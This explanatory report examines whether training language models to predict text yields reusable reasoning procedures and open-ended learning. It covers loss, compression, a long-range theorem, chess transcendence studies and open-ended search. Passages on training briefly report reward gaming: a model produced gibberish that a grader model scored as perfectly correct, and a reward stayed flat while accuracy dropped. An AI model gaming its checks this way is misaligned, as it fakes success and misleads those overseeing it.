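# Does predicting internet text build the parts of an open-ended general intelligence?

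## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained on trillions of words of text, with the single task of predicting what comes next from the text so far. Together with further training, this has produced systems that hold conversations, write software and solve mathematical problems, although nobody programmed those abilities individually.

People wrote much of the training text while inventing, arguing, proving and explaining things. According to one line of argument, a model cannot predict this record of human thinking well unless it forms some of the procedures that produced it, such as drawing a rule from examples, or trying an approach and backtracking when it fails. These procedures would be reusable parts of a general intelligence. Combined in the right way, they might make a system that goes on learning and discovering indefinitely.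 Some of the dispute over this argument is about evidence, and a fair amount comes from people using the same few words for different things.

### Predicting the next token

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its *vocabulary*. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) published six language models with their data and code. All but the smallest have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion. The model uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

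To train it, developers run the network over real text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The measure of error is the *cross-entropy loss*. For a text with $n$ tokens to predict, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for the token at position $i$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave it. In words: take the probability of the right token, take its logarithm, flip the sign, and average over the text. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a token that the model rated nearly impossible costs a lot.

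Take the sentence "Three plus three is six." The model sees the first word and has to predict the rest. With invented but reasonable probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| plus | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| three | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| six | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The average is 1.53. A network that had learned nothing and gave all 250,624 tokens the same probability would score 12.4 on every prediction. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then makes those changes. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 of these steps, each on about 34 million tokens.

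Now suppose the model cannot add and gives "six" a probability of 0.10, roughly what it would get by guessing among number words. The loss on that token rises to 2.30 and the average to 1.94. This increase in loss is the only pressure on the model to learn addition. The model could remove it either by learning to add or by memorising the sentence, and the loss on this sentence would be the same.

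Memorization can achieve the lowest possible loss on the training text, using a table of counts that lists how often each token followed each string. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) treats this table as the reference point for pretraining. But the table is blank for any string that never occurred in the training text, and almost every long string is new. A network that predicts fresh text well must therefore do more than look things up, though experiments are needed to determine how much more.

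Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the common dismissal of models, "it only predicts the next token", confuses the task that shaped a system with the procedures inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is not thinking about either. The argument shows that a system shaped by prediction could contain general procedures, but not whether any particular model does.

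This exercise was a practical choice because training needs trillions of examples with a known right answer, and any collection of human writing supplies them, as the essay *Process vs. Product* points out. But the formula weights every token equally, so a comma counts as much as the word a proof depends on. Some facts also appear far more often than others, and *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the resulting imbalance as a primary source of false statements by models. The same imbalance would affect kinds of thinking that people seldom write down.

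### The stages of training in 2026

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage, and takes most of the computing power. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 7.1 trillion. Pretraining data is no longer all human writing. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software, including other models, generated them. These include worked mathematical solutions and examples of planning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 also lists data from other models alongside internet text, but gives no amounts. So when a recent model shows a habit of reasoning, the habit may come from synthetic text made to teach it.

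Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text rather than answering questions. Verma (2026) gives the standard example in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training. When asked for the capital of France, a base model may respond by asking for the capital of Germany, because quiz questions tend to appear in lists. Many developers now add a *mid-training* stage, which *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes as common to frontier models. This stage keeps the same prediction task but changes the training text. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion further tokens, with more long documents, more reasoning, and records of models carrying out tasks with tools. Developers often still call the result a base model. This makes the term ambiguous in experiments, since a "base" model of 2026 may already have seen many worked examples of the skill being tested.

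*Post-training* covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses, still by raising the probability of each next token. In preference tuning, they show it pairs of answers and train it towards the one that people, or a model standing in for them, preferred. The order of the stages varies. Instella-MoE went through fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. For its largest model, the K2 Team began with reinforcement learning, training five specialist models in areas such as search and scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into one model and fine-tuned that model to repair the gaps.

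*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* changes what the model learns from. The model makes its own attempts at a task $x$, a program checks each attempt $y$ and returns a reward $r(x,y)$, and training raises the probability of whatever led to high rewards:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]$$

The method doesn't need a human example of how to reach the answer, only a way to check the answer. The *verifier* is whatever does the checking, for example by comparing a number with a known answer or running a program's tests. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, state that the method is confined to fields where automatic checks exist, chiefly mathematics and code. The check can also measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real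 accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### What "open-ended" means

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) give the most widely used definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system is open-ended, for a given observer, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact can be a scientific paper, an aircraft design, or a way of playing Go.

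The formal version imagines an observer who has seen every artifact up to time $t$ and uses them to predict a later one, at time $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction. The system is *novel* if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\, T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and however surprising some future artifact would be, a more surprising one comes after it. The system is *learnable* if

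$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. The paper's informal example is a student following another laboratory's papers. Later papers keep going beyond what the student could have foreseen, but reading the earlier ones helps the student predict them.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first shows static in which each dot takes one of 256 shades uniformly at random. An observer's predictions improve until it has learned this distribution. After that, the expected cross-entropy loss is $\ln 256$, about 5.5 per dot, for every future frame. No frame is harder to predict than any other, so static is learnable but soon stops being novel. The second television switches every so often to an arbitrary new pattern of noise.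 Each switch may surprise the observer, but nothing about the old channels helps predict the next one, so this television is novel but not learnable. Without the learnability condition, it would count as an endless source of discovery.

*TerraLingua* (2026) found something similar in an experiment where populations of language-model agents produced written artifacts under several conditions. Two conditions produced more novel artifacts than the one that encouraged creativity, but they scored lower on a combined measure of complexity (0.63 and 0.60, against 0.73). In those two conditions, later artifacts also built less on earlier ones, and the researchers concluded that the extra novelty was mostly noise.

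Real systems can meet the definition for a time and then stop. AdA is an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. It kept acquiring new abilities, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the tasks and the network's size were limited. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month. The term is useful because a system that is nearly exhausted can still look limitless over a week.

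Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. No Go program would be novel to an oracle that already knew perfect play, and a superhuman program at some point stops being learnable for an average player. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset, just as the television showing static was not, though the model's output is far richer. They allow that retraining on new data, which developers already do, could get around this limit, and that a model might also do so by recombining ideas from its prompt if something outside it checked the results.

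The definition's two conditions are clear enough to debate, but *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) maintains that the field still has no rigorous definition. The learnability condition is strict, since a single misleading artifact would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a softer version, which requires only that extra history be unlikely to make predictions worse.

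### Pieces and a working learner

In this report, a *piece* of general intelligence means a procedure inside a model that serves many tasks. Induction from examples, backtracking and analogy are candidates. A stored answer does not count, nor does a trick that works only for sums under a hundred. The evidence for a piece is success on material unlike the training text, and signs that different tasks use the same procedure, so that damaging it harms them all.

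A system can have the pieces it needs without using them well. *Assembly* is the further step of getting it to select and combine those pieces, unaided, until they solve a whole problem. Verma's search agent is a small example of a system that failed at this step. Verma fine-tuned a model on thousands of demonstrations in which an expert searched, found the results thin, searched again with a better query, and only then answered. On a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. The demonstrations had shown it how to search again, but it lacked the judgement of when a second search was worth making.

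An open-ended learner also has to find problems worth working on, tell good results from bad ones, and keep what it has learned so that later results can build on it. It may also have to change the terms in which it poses its problems. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) emphasizes this last ability, distinguishing systems that solve tasks within a fixed set of concepts and tests from systems that can revise those concepts and tests. A model could be excellent at solving such tasks without ever revising the concepts or tests behind them.

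### Three questions and three views

The original argument runs several claims together, and they can fail separately.

1. Does human text carry traces of the procedures that produced it? A published proof is the end of a process that probably included wrong turns, and the author usually deletes those.
2. Does training on prediction extract such traces as reusable procedures? Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a reason for hope and a reason for doubt. Text is full of actions and their consequences, so predicting it may teach a model how the world behaves. But producing a plausible continuation does not guarantee a correct forecast of what an unfamiliar action would do.
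3. Can the procedures be assembled into an open-ended learner, and if so, by what?

The project could still succeed even if the answer to one of these questions is no. For example, if finished text leaves out the mistakes made while producing it, developers can generate text that includes them, or use reinforcement learning to let a model make its own. But it would then be wrong to credit the result to predicting text that people wrote.

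There are three main views. The first is that prediction alone is enough, because predicting human writing well enough would require general intelligence, including the ability to put its parts together. The second is that prediction supplies most of the parts, but further training and search must put them together. Hughes and colleagues fit here because they expect open-endedness to come from combining language models with open-ended search. The third, sceptical view is that text records results but leaves out the thinking, so a model trained to predict it learns what written discoveries look like but not how to make them.

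## The case that prediction alone is enough

The first of the three views is that a model needs only much better prediction, and no other kind of training, to reach general intelligence. The argument for it has three premises.

1. What people write depends on the processes behind it, which include events in the world and the writer's own thinking.
2. A model can get a low enough loss on new text only by modelling those processes.
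3. The processes include general thinking, such as planning, explaining and proving.
4. So a model that predicts text well enough contains general thinking.

Getting from there to a working general intelligence requires two more assumptions. Real training has to reach the loss described in premise 2, and people have to be able to get the model to use what it contains. Defenders of the argument state these assumptions less often.

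### From a speculation to a theory

The argument entered the field as a guess in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2. The guess was that a large enough language model would start to learn the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing, because this would help it predict that writing. For instance, if a web page quotes a French sentence and then gives the English, a model that can translate will put a higher probability on the English words.

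They also had a small mathematical reason. A translation exercise can be written as one string, with the instruction first, then the English text, then the French. Conventional training scores a model only on the French, while next-token prediction scores it on the whole string. A model that makes the best possible predictions throughout the string therefore also makes the best possible predictions on the French. It doesn't follow that training ever gets close to perfect prediction. In the team's early experiments, models learned much more slowly from next-token prediction than when trained directly on the task.

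The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. It was then tested on tasks for which it had no specific training. On questions about short passages, it scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, without using the test's own training set of at least 127,000 examples. This was good evidence that learning to predict text also produces other skills. But web pages contain many questions and answers, and answering questions about a passage falls far short of making a discovery.

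Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the paper and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, made a much stronger claim in a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that a network learns a world model when it is trained to predict the next word accurately. Later that month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that led to it, including the writer's thoughts, feelings and ideas.

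Patel asked where better-than-human insight would come from. Sutskever suggested asking the model what someone with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He argued that the data need not include such a person, because a good enough model could extrapolate from the ordinary people it does include. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He also thought it quite likely that general AI would take a somewhat different form from the models of the time.

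Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, had already given this idea a framework by distinguishing a model from the characters in its text. In this framework, the model is like the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops but have no aims. The characters are like things that obey those laws, so they can have goals, plans and very different levels of ability. On this view, a model's ability isn't limited to that of the cleverest author in its training text, because the model can learn the regularities that connect all the examples, and these also cover situations nobody has written about. According to the essay, this could fail if some of the necessary predictions are too hard for current methods to learn, or if human text contains too little information to learn them from.

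### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay from July 2026, disputes the common claim that a model trained on human writing can be only as clever as the humans. It uses an example that it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on AI risk. Doctors facing a new disease that they don't understand record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. They need no insight into the disease to record the fever, but predicting it in advance does take insight. A model that kept improving its predictions would at some point have to work out things that the doctors never knew.

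Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the list could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict what comes next. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses 49,990,139,543 as an example of such a product. If factoring is as hard as most mathematicians believe, any model that reads the list this way must fail to predict the factors once the numbers get large enough.

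So the task can require more than human ability. But a model won't necessarily learn to do every hard task in its training text. The product above has about 20,000 candidates for its smaller prime factor. A model that guesses evenly among them has a loss of about 10 on that factor, and division then gives the other one. Lists like this are a tiny part of the web, so a model can lower its average loss far more by improving its grammar, factual knowledge and sense of how different people write. Even at the lowest loss that real training reaches, the model may still be guessing the primes.

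### Prediction as compression

The best theoretical support for premise 2 comes from data compression. Sutskever explained the link in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* transcribes. Any predictor can serve as a compressor, because a coding scheme can give shorter codes to tokens with higher predicted probability. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is the pretraining loss expressed in bits, where one unit of loss equals about 1.44 bits.

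Take all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 00 to 99. Both sender and receiver have the list of questions, and the sender has to transmit the answers. The cost depends on what the shared predictor has learned:

| What the predictor has learned | Bits for the 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Answers lie between 0 and 198 | about 76,000 |
| How often each answer occurs | about 74,000 |
| How to work out the last digit, but nothing else | about 43,000 |
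| How to add | 0, plus about 400 for the rule |

The first figure is $10{,}000 \times \log_2 199$. The last is for a computer program about 50 characters long, in a language the receiver already has. Knowing which answers are common saves very few bits. Knowing part of the procedure saves many, and knowing all of it means the answers themselves need no bits. So the best compressor for a large enough collection of sums is one that can add.

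A rule saves bits only when the collection is large enough, though. Listing twenty sums takes only about 150 bits, which is less than a 400-bit rule. This is a further disadvantage for kinds of thinking that people seldom write down, because the text contains few examples of them.

Training a real network doesn't usually minimize the number of bits in its weights, so it needn't favor a rule over a memorized list. But the network's storage is limited. If each weight takes 16 bits, the largest K2-Horizon model has about 0.4 bits of storage per token of pretraining text, far too little to memorize all of it. There is also some evidence that networks can switch from a list to a rule. In *grokking*, a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly starts getting new ones right. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* tracked networks through this change and found that their complexity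 rose as they memorized and fell as they generalized.

Compression also suggests why the resulting procedures might be reusable. Sutskever's central thought experiment compares compressing two files separately with compressing them together. A good compressor should need no more space to compress them together, and any space it saves measures the structure they share. If one file contains sums and the other contains shop receipts, the compressor has to store the rule for addition only once. By the same reasoning, a network that compresses the whole web should reuse the structure that different parts of the web share.

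Carried to its limit, this gives an ideal predictor, which Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It considers every program that could produce the text so far, $x$, and gives a program $\pi$ of $\ell(\pi)$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell(\pi)}$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{\pi \text{ produces } x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(\pi)}$$

The ideal predictor halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and eliminates programs that get a token wrong. It uses the remaining programs to predict the next token. If a 400-bit program predicts a body of text well, the ideal predictor's total loss on that text will exceed the program's by at most 400 bits, however long the text is. So if short programs for general thinking exist and help to predict human writing, the ideal predictor will soon predict it as well as they do.

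No computer can run it, because that would mean running every possible program. Sutskever connects it to practice by describing a neural network as a small computer and training as a search over the programs that computer can run. The analogy is helpful, but no one has proved that training finds anything close to the shortest program.

### What the long-range theorem proves

Pretraining scores a model one token at a time. Cao and Vempala proved in December 2025 that, under certain conditions, a model that does well on each token can't drift into nonsense over a paragraph.

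A checker reads a real document up to some point, then reads the next $k$ tokens, which come from either the document or the model. It flags those tokens if something is wrong, such as bad grammar or a false step in a calculation. The checker's *advantage* is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents. The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text in order while updating a working memory. If training finds the network of a given size with the lowest possible loss, and a slightly larger network would lower the loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$, then no checker up to a chosen size has an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

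The proof turns any successful checker into a better model. Write $q(s\mid x)$ for the model's probability of continuation $s$ after text $x$, and let $d(x,s)$ be 1 if the checker flags it and 0 otherwise. If the checker has advantage $\alpha$, reduce the probability of everything it flags:

$$q'(s\mid x)\ \propto\ q(s\mid x)\,e^{-\alpha\, d(x,s)}$$

Applying this adjustment to successive blocks of text lowers the average loss per token by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. For a window of $k = 10$ tokens and an advantage of $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 0.00025. A slightly larger network is big enough to include the adjustment. So if even the best larger network hardly improves the loss, no such checker can exist, and we can conclude this without knowing what the checker would have looked for.

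This supports premise 2 because it connects the loss on single tokens with correctness over longer stretches. A model trained on correct derivations that a small network can check would itself write mostly correct derivations within the window. But the conditions are demanding. The result is for a different design from the transformer, which most current language models use, and real training doesn't find the lowest possible loss. The required network stays fairly small as $k$ grows, but the bound on its running time becomes very large. If the bound's unspecified constant is taken as 1, the bound for the 10-token example is the checker's running time multiplied by a number about 4,000 digits long. A practical network might need far less time, but showing that would take a different proof.

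The averaging is a bigger problem for the strong argument. If original mathematics occupies fewer than one in ten positions in the training documents, a model could get all of it wrong without any checker reaching an advantage of 0.1. The theorem also covers only output, so a network that passes every check may have produced its text by a quite different process from the one people used.

### Chess models that outplayed their sources

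Experimental evidence also suggests that a predictor can outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, with 50 million weights each, on human chess games written as text. The models received neither a board nor a list of the rules. One learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. The team rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

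The first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not beat the best players in its data. The successes also depended on *temperature*, a setting that changes how a model turns probabilities into choices. At temperature $\tau$, the chance of choosing each move is usually proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the model originally gave that move. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near zero, such as the 0.001 that produced the high ratings, makes the model pick the most likely move almost every time.

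To see why this helps, suppose that many weak players, given the same position, each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A perfect predictor reproduces these proportions, so it also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it finds the best move 73% of the time, and this approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, which the best move wins because their mistakes are split among six others.

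But a blunder that most players make would win the vote. This fits the researchers' explanation for the third model, that stronger players vary less in their choices. They found less variety in its training games, though they could check only common positions. For the 1000-rated model, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

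Zhang and colleagues caution that they showed a model removing errors, which isn't evidence that it can devise solutions a human expert couldn't. Their theory also poses a problem for the claim that prediction alone is enough. They prove that a perfect predictor, sampled at temperature 1, can't outscore the best of its sources, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The improvement comes from the sampling temperature, which people choose after training.

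That proof assumes that every source is equally likely to deal with every situation, which isn't true of the web. Chemists write much of the chemistry and lawyers much of the law, so a model that merely copied the typical author on each subject could outperform any of them overall. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways of exceeding one's sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They trained models on data from simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped the models surpass the experts. The chess result is an example of denoising, and the chemists and lawyers illustrate selection. Both make better use of what people can already do, so a predictor would need a great deal of generalization to become a discoverer.

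### Where the objections land

One objection is that pretraining teaches a model to estimate the probability of each continuation in text like its training text, so truth matters only as far as it affects what people write. If a base model is prompted with "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", the right prediction is something like "still unknown", even if the model contains enough biology to work out a cure. Adding the heading of a medical textbook from 2050 doesn't help much, because a page with that heading on today's web is almost certainly fiction, and a better predictor is better at recognizing this. Early in training, a model improves its predictions mostly by getting facts right, but later more of the improvement comes from anticipating what people get wrong.

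This weakens the assumption that people can get the model to use what it contains, but it doesn't refute any of the three premises. A detailed enough prompt might draw out the cure, but the person writing it might have to know most of the answer already. Training the model on example questions and answers changes which text it predicts, but the people who wrote those answers didn't know the cure either.

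Sutskever's idea of asking a model what an imaginary genius would do has a related difficulty. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that a perfect simulator of human text still simulates humans, however much computing power it has. ("Foom" is slang for runaway self-improvement.) The essay grants that such a model could write in one pass what took groups of people long editing and debate, and that it could extrapolate somewhat past the cleverest authors. It is easy to imagine someone who is faster and makes fewer mistakes, but much harder to predict which new abilities a far greater intelligence would have, how they would combine, or what a society of such minds would have taught one another.

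If this is right, the conclusion holds for human thinking but doesn't extend far beyond it. The essay's postscript makes an exception for mathematics and perhaps coding, where automatic checks could help generate training data far above human level. The exception is large, but it relies on those checks as well as prediction.

Premise 2 has a separate problem, because different processes can produce the same text. Suppose medical notes show that patients who took a certain drug recovered more often. The drug may work, or doctors may have given it mostly to patients who were less ill. Both accounts can predict the notes equally well, and so have the same loss. Even Solomonoff's ideal predictor would keep both and give more weight to the one with the shorter program. But the two accounts predict different results if doctors gave the drug to everyone. A researcher could run a trial to find out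 which is right, while a model in pretraining can learn only from what people have recorded.

This refutes the claim that low loss always requires learning the true process. It weakens the overall argument less, because human text includes a huge number of reports on experiments, and a model can learn from those. The problem remains where nobody has run the relevant experiment. In the example of the new disease, a model might learn to predict the fever from case notes alone, but it could do so without knowing which medicine would help.

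Premise 1 is hard to deny as stated. Sceptics can accept it and still argue that finished writing leaves out most of the thinking that went into it, which would undermine the inference from premise 1 to premise 2.

The abilities of current models don't show whether prediction alone is enough, because the strongest ones have also had a great deal of other training. The newsletter essay that tells the story of the doctors also includes a question about how many faces each half of a cube has after the cube is cut in two. An old Llama model from Facebook answered three, and a modern model gets it right. That is clear progress, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from better prediction and how much from everything else developers have added.

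### Sutskever's later view

By late 2025 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, no longer expected more pretraining to be enough. In a second interview with Patel, published that November as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He compared models to a more extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A student who does very well after 100 hours, he said, will probably have the better career.

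A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the amount of data used to pretrain a model and knows much less than the model, yet avoids some of its mistakes. Evolution could explain this advantage in sight or movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. It doesn't explain mathematics and coding well, so Sutskever suspects that people have a better way of learning.

He still valued pretraining data for their volume and for capturing "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But the data are finite, and he didn't believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He had also come to doubt the goal of building a finished mind that can already do every job. He thought people had come to imagine general AI this way partly because pretraining improves a model at nearly everything at once. Humans don't meet that standard, since they lack most of the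 knowledge it requires and rely on continual learning. He pictured a superintelligence as more like a brilliant 15-year-old who is ready to learn a profession.

Sutskever's change of emphasis carries some weight, because few people had done more to promote the original idea. But his company has raised $3 billion to try something different, and others can't assess the learning principle he thinks is missing because he declined to describe it. The change is also smaller than it looks, since he already had doubts in 2023 about the final form of general AI. He didn't retract the claim that prediction captures the processes behind text. When Patel asked whether pretraining could supply even the emotional sense that guides human decisions, he said it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious".

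## The case that prediction supplies parts which further training and search must assemble

Someone can share Sutskever's later doubts about pretraining and still hold the second view, that pretraining supplies most of the parts of a general intelligence. People who hold this view disagree about what the parts are and how best to assemble them.

### Variation and selection

Hughes and colleagues think that training on fixed data supplies something earlier attempts at open-endedness lacked, although they don't count the resulting models as open-ended. Many of those earlier attempts copied evolution. In these, a program keeps an archive of things it has made, such as robot designs or pieces of code. It picks one and changes it (*mutation*), then judges the result and keeps it if it is good enough (*selection*). An entry that looks unremarkable may later lead to something the program could not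 have reached directly.

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) warns that an unguided search through possible programs might need an astronomical number of attempts to find the first valid one. Earlier designers avoided this by restricting what could change, which also restricted what the search could find. POET, for example, evolves terrains together with the agents that learn to cross them, so it stops producing novelty once the agents can cross every terrain its settings allow. AlphaGo kept discovering new strategies by playing against itself, but only within the game of Go.

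Selection was at least as hard, because an open-ended search has no final goal to measure progress against. A search that rewards novelty tends to fill up with trivial variations. Another rule is to have the agent practise whatever it is currently getting better at. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes how an agent following this rule might rearrange silverware forever, because each arrangement is slightly new and can be learned, though none is worth learning.

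A language model can help with both steps. Its training text contains many examples of people adapting ideas, so it can make a sensible change to a program when asked to modify it. The text also contains a huge amount of writing about what people find interesting or boring. Jeff Clune, one of the OMNI researchers, adapted Newton's remark to say that modern AI sees further by "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets".

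OMNI tested the second ability in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. The training program favored tasks on which the agent was improving. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting, and the program divided the sampling weight of the boring ones by 1,000. If the agent were improving equally on all 105 easier tasks, it would spend 14% of its practice on interesting tasks without this filter and 99.4% with one that made no mistakes. In Crafter and two other simulated worlds, agents trained with the filter beat agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by the agent's progress alone.

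This is evidence that pretraining gives a model some sense of what people find interesting. But the test was easy, because the boring tasks were the interesting ones repeated with different numbers. It takes much less judgement to see that collecting seven pieces of wood is like collecting six than to see that a research idea is promising.

A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model invent the tasks as well. The model is given a few related tasks from the archive and proposes a new one, and a second step compares the proposal with the most similar archived tasks. The researchers liken this to checking the literature before publishing. They separate the two steps partly because models are often better at judging solutions than at producing good ones. If that holds for ideas in general, a search can generate many poor proposals and still work, as long as its judge is reliable.

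Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described weaknesses in both abilities in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). On variation, he said that ChatGPT has about three jokes, and that a model asked ten times to reflect on a book chapter gives much the same answer each time. The lack of variety is easy to miss because each answer looks fine alone. On selection, he described training a model on mathematics problems with a second model as the grader. The scores suddenly became perfect because the grader rated solutions as certainly correct even though they began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Developers can train the grader to reject this string, but Karpathy expects that other nonsense strings would still get high scores.

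A search puts the same kind of pressure on the model that judges its proposals, because it keeps whatever scores well. That model may choose well enough among ordinary proposals and still fail after thousands of rounds. Hughes and colleagues want a source of evidence outside the model, such as an experiment, partly so that the system can refute its own ideas.

They also explain why a fixed dataset is unlikely to teach the whole process. Such a dataset could exist in principle, because if someone built a superhuman system, everything it had trained on would be one. But they doubt anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. What counts as new depends on what the system has already made and what its observers have learned from it, so the system has to adapt as it goes. The dataset would also have to show how ideas develop, and the sceptics' case starts from the fact that people seldom keep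 a neat record of that.

### Choosing what to learn from

Two years earlier, Jiang and colleagues had argued more generally that the main difficulty in AI was shifting from learning from data to deciding what data to learn from. A fixed dataset is always incomplete and gradually goes out of date. Reinforcement learning inside a fixed simulator has the same problem, because the agent can explore only what the simulator's designers put there.

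Letting a system learn from its own experience doesn't automatically solve this. Their example is an assistant that shops online. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits more often, and most of its new training data comes from there. It gets better at using Amazon and earns higher rewards, until it stops visiting other shops. The new data then only reflects what the assistant already does, so retraining changes nothing, even if other shops have better deals.

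To escape, the system has to look for data that would improve it. Jiang and colleagues propose choosing the next task $m$ by maximizing

$$C(m,\pi)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i \Delta_D(m,m_i)\;-\;\sum_k \beta_k\,\Delta_G(m,\bar m_k)$$

where $\pi$ is the current system and $C$ is how much it could learn from the task. The second term measures how far the task is from the best tasks found so far, $m_i$, and rewards diversity. The third measures its distance from a set of example tasks that people care about, $\bar m_k$, and penalizes irrelevance. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta_k$ set the importance of each. With invented scores, and the weights already included, the shopping assistant's choice might look like this:

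| Possible next task | Learning potential | Diversity | Irrelevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy another book on Amazon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort the words on a web page by their third letter | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Find the same book at an unfamiliar shop | 6 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The sorting task would rank first on learning potential alone, and adding diversity would increase its lead. Only the third term rules it out. But Jiang and colleagues didn't offer a specific way to pursue this criterion, which requires judging how relevant or different a task is. A model pretrained on human writing can make rough judgements of this kind, so pretraining can supply something that exploration needs.

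Their argument shows that a learner with a fixed source of data eventually runs out of things to learn, but not that the learner must choose all its new data itself. They allow for people to guide the search. Developers already do much of this when they find a model's weaknesses and collect data to fix them. A system that depends on this help could keep improving for a long time, but people would be doing part of the assembly.

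### Three ceilings and two closures

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gave another version of the view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that models learn mostly from data that humans produce, so stopping there would not be a coincidence. Demski conceded this but replied that each new kind of training raises the limit.

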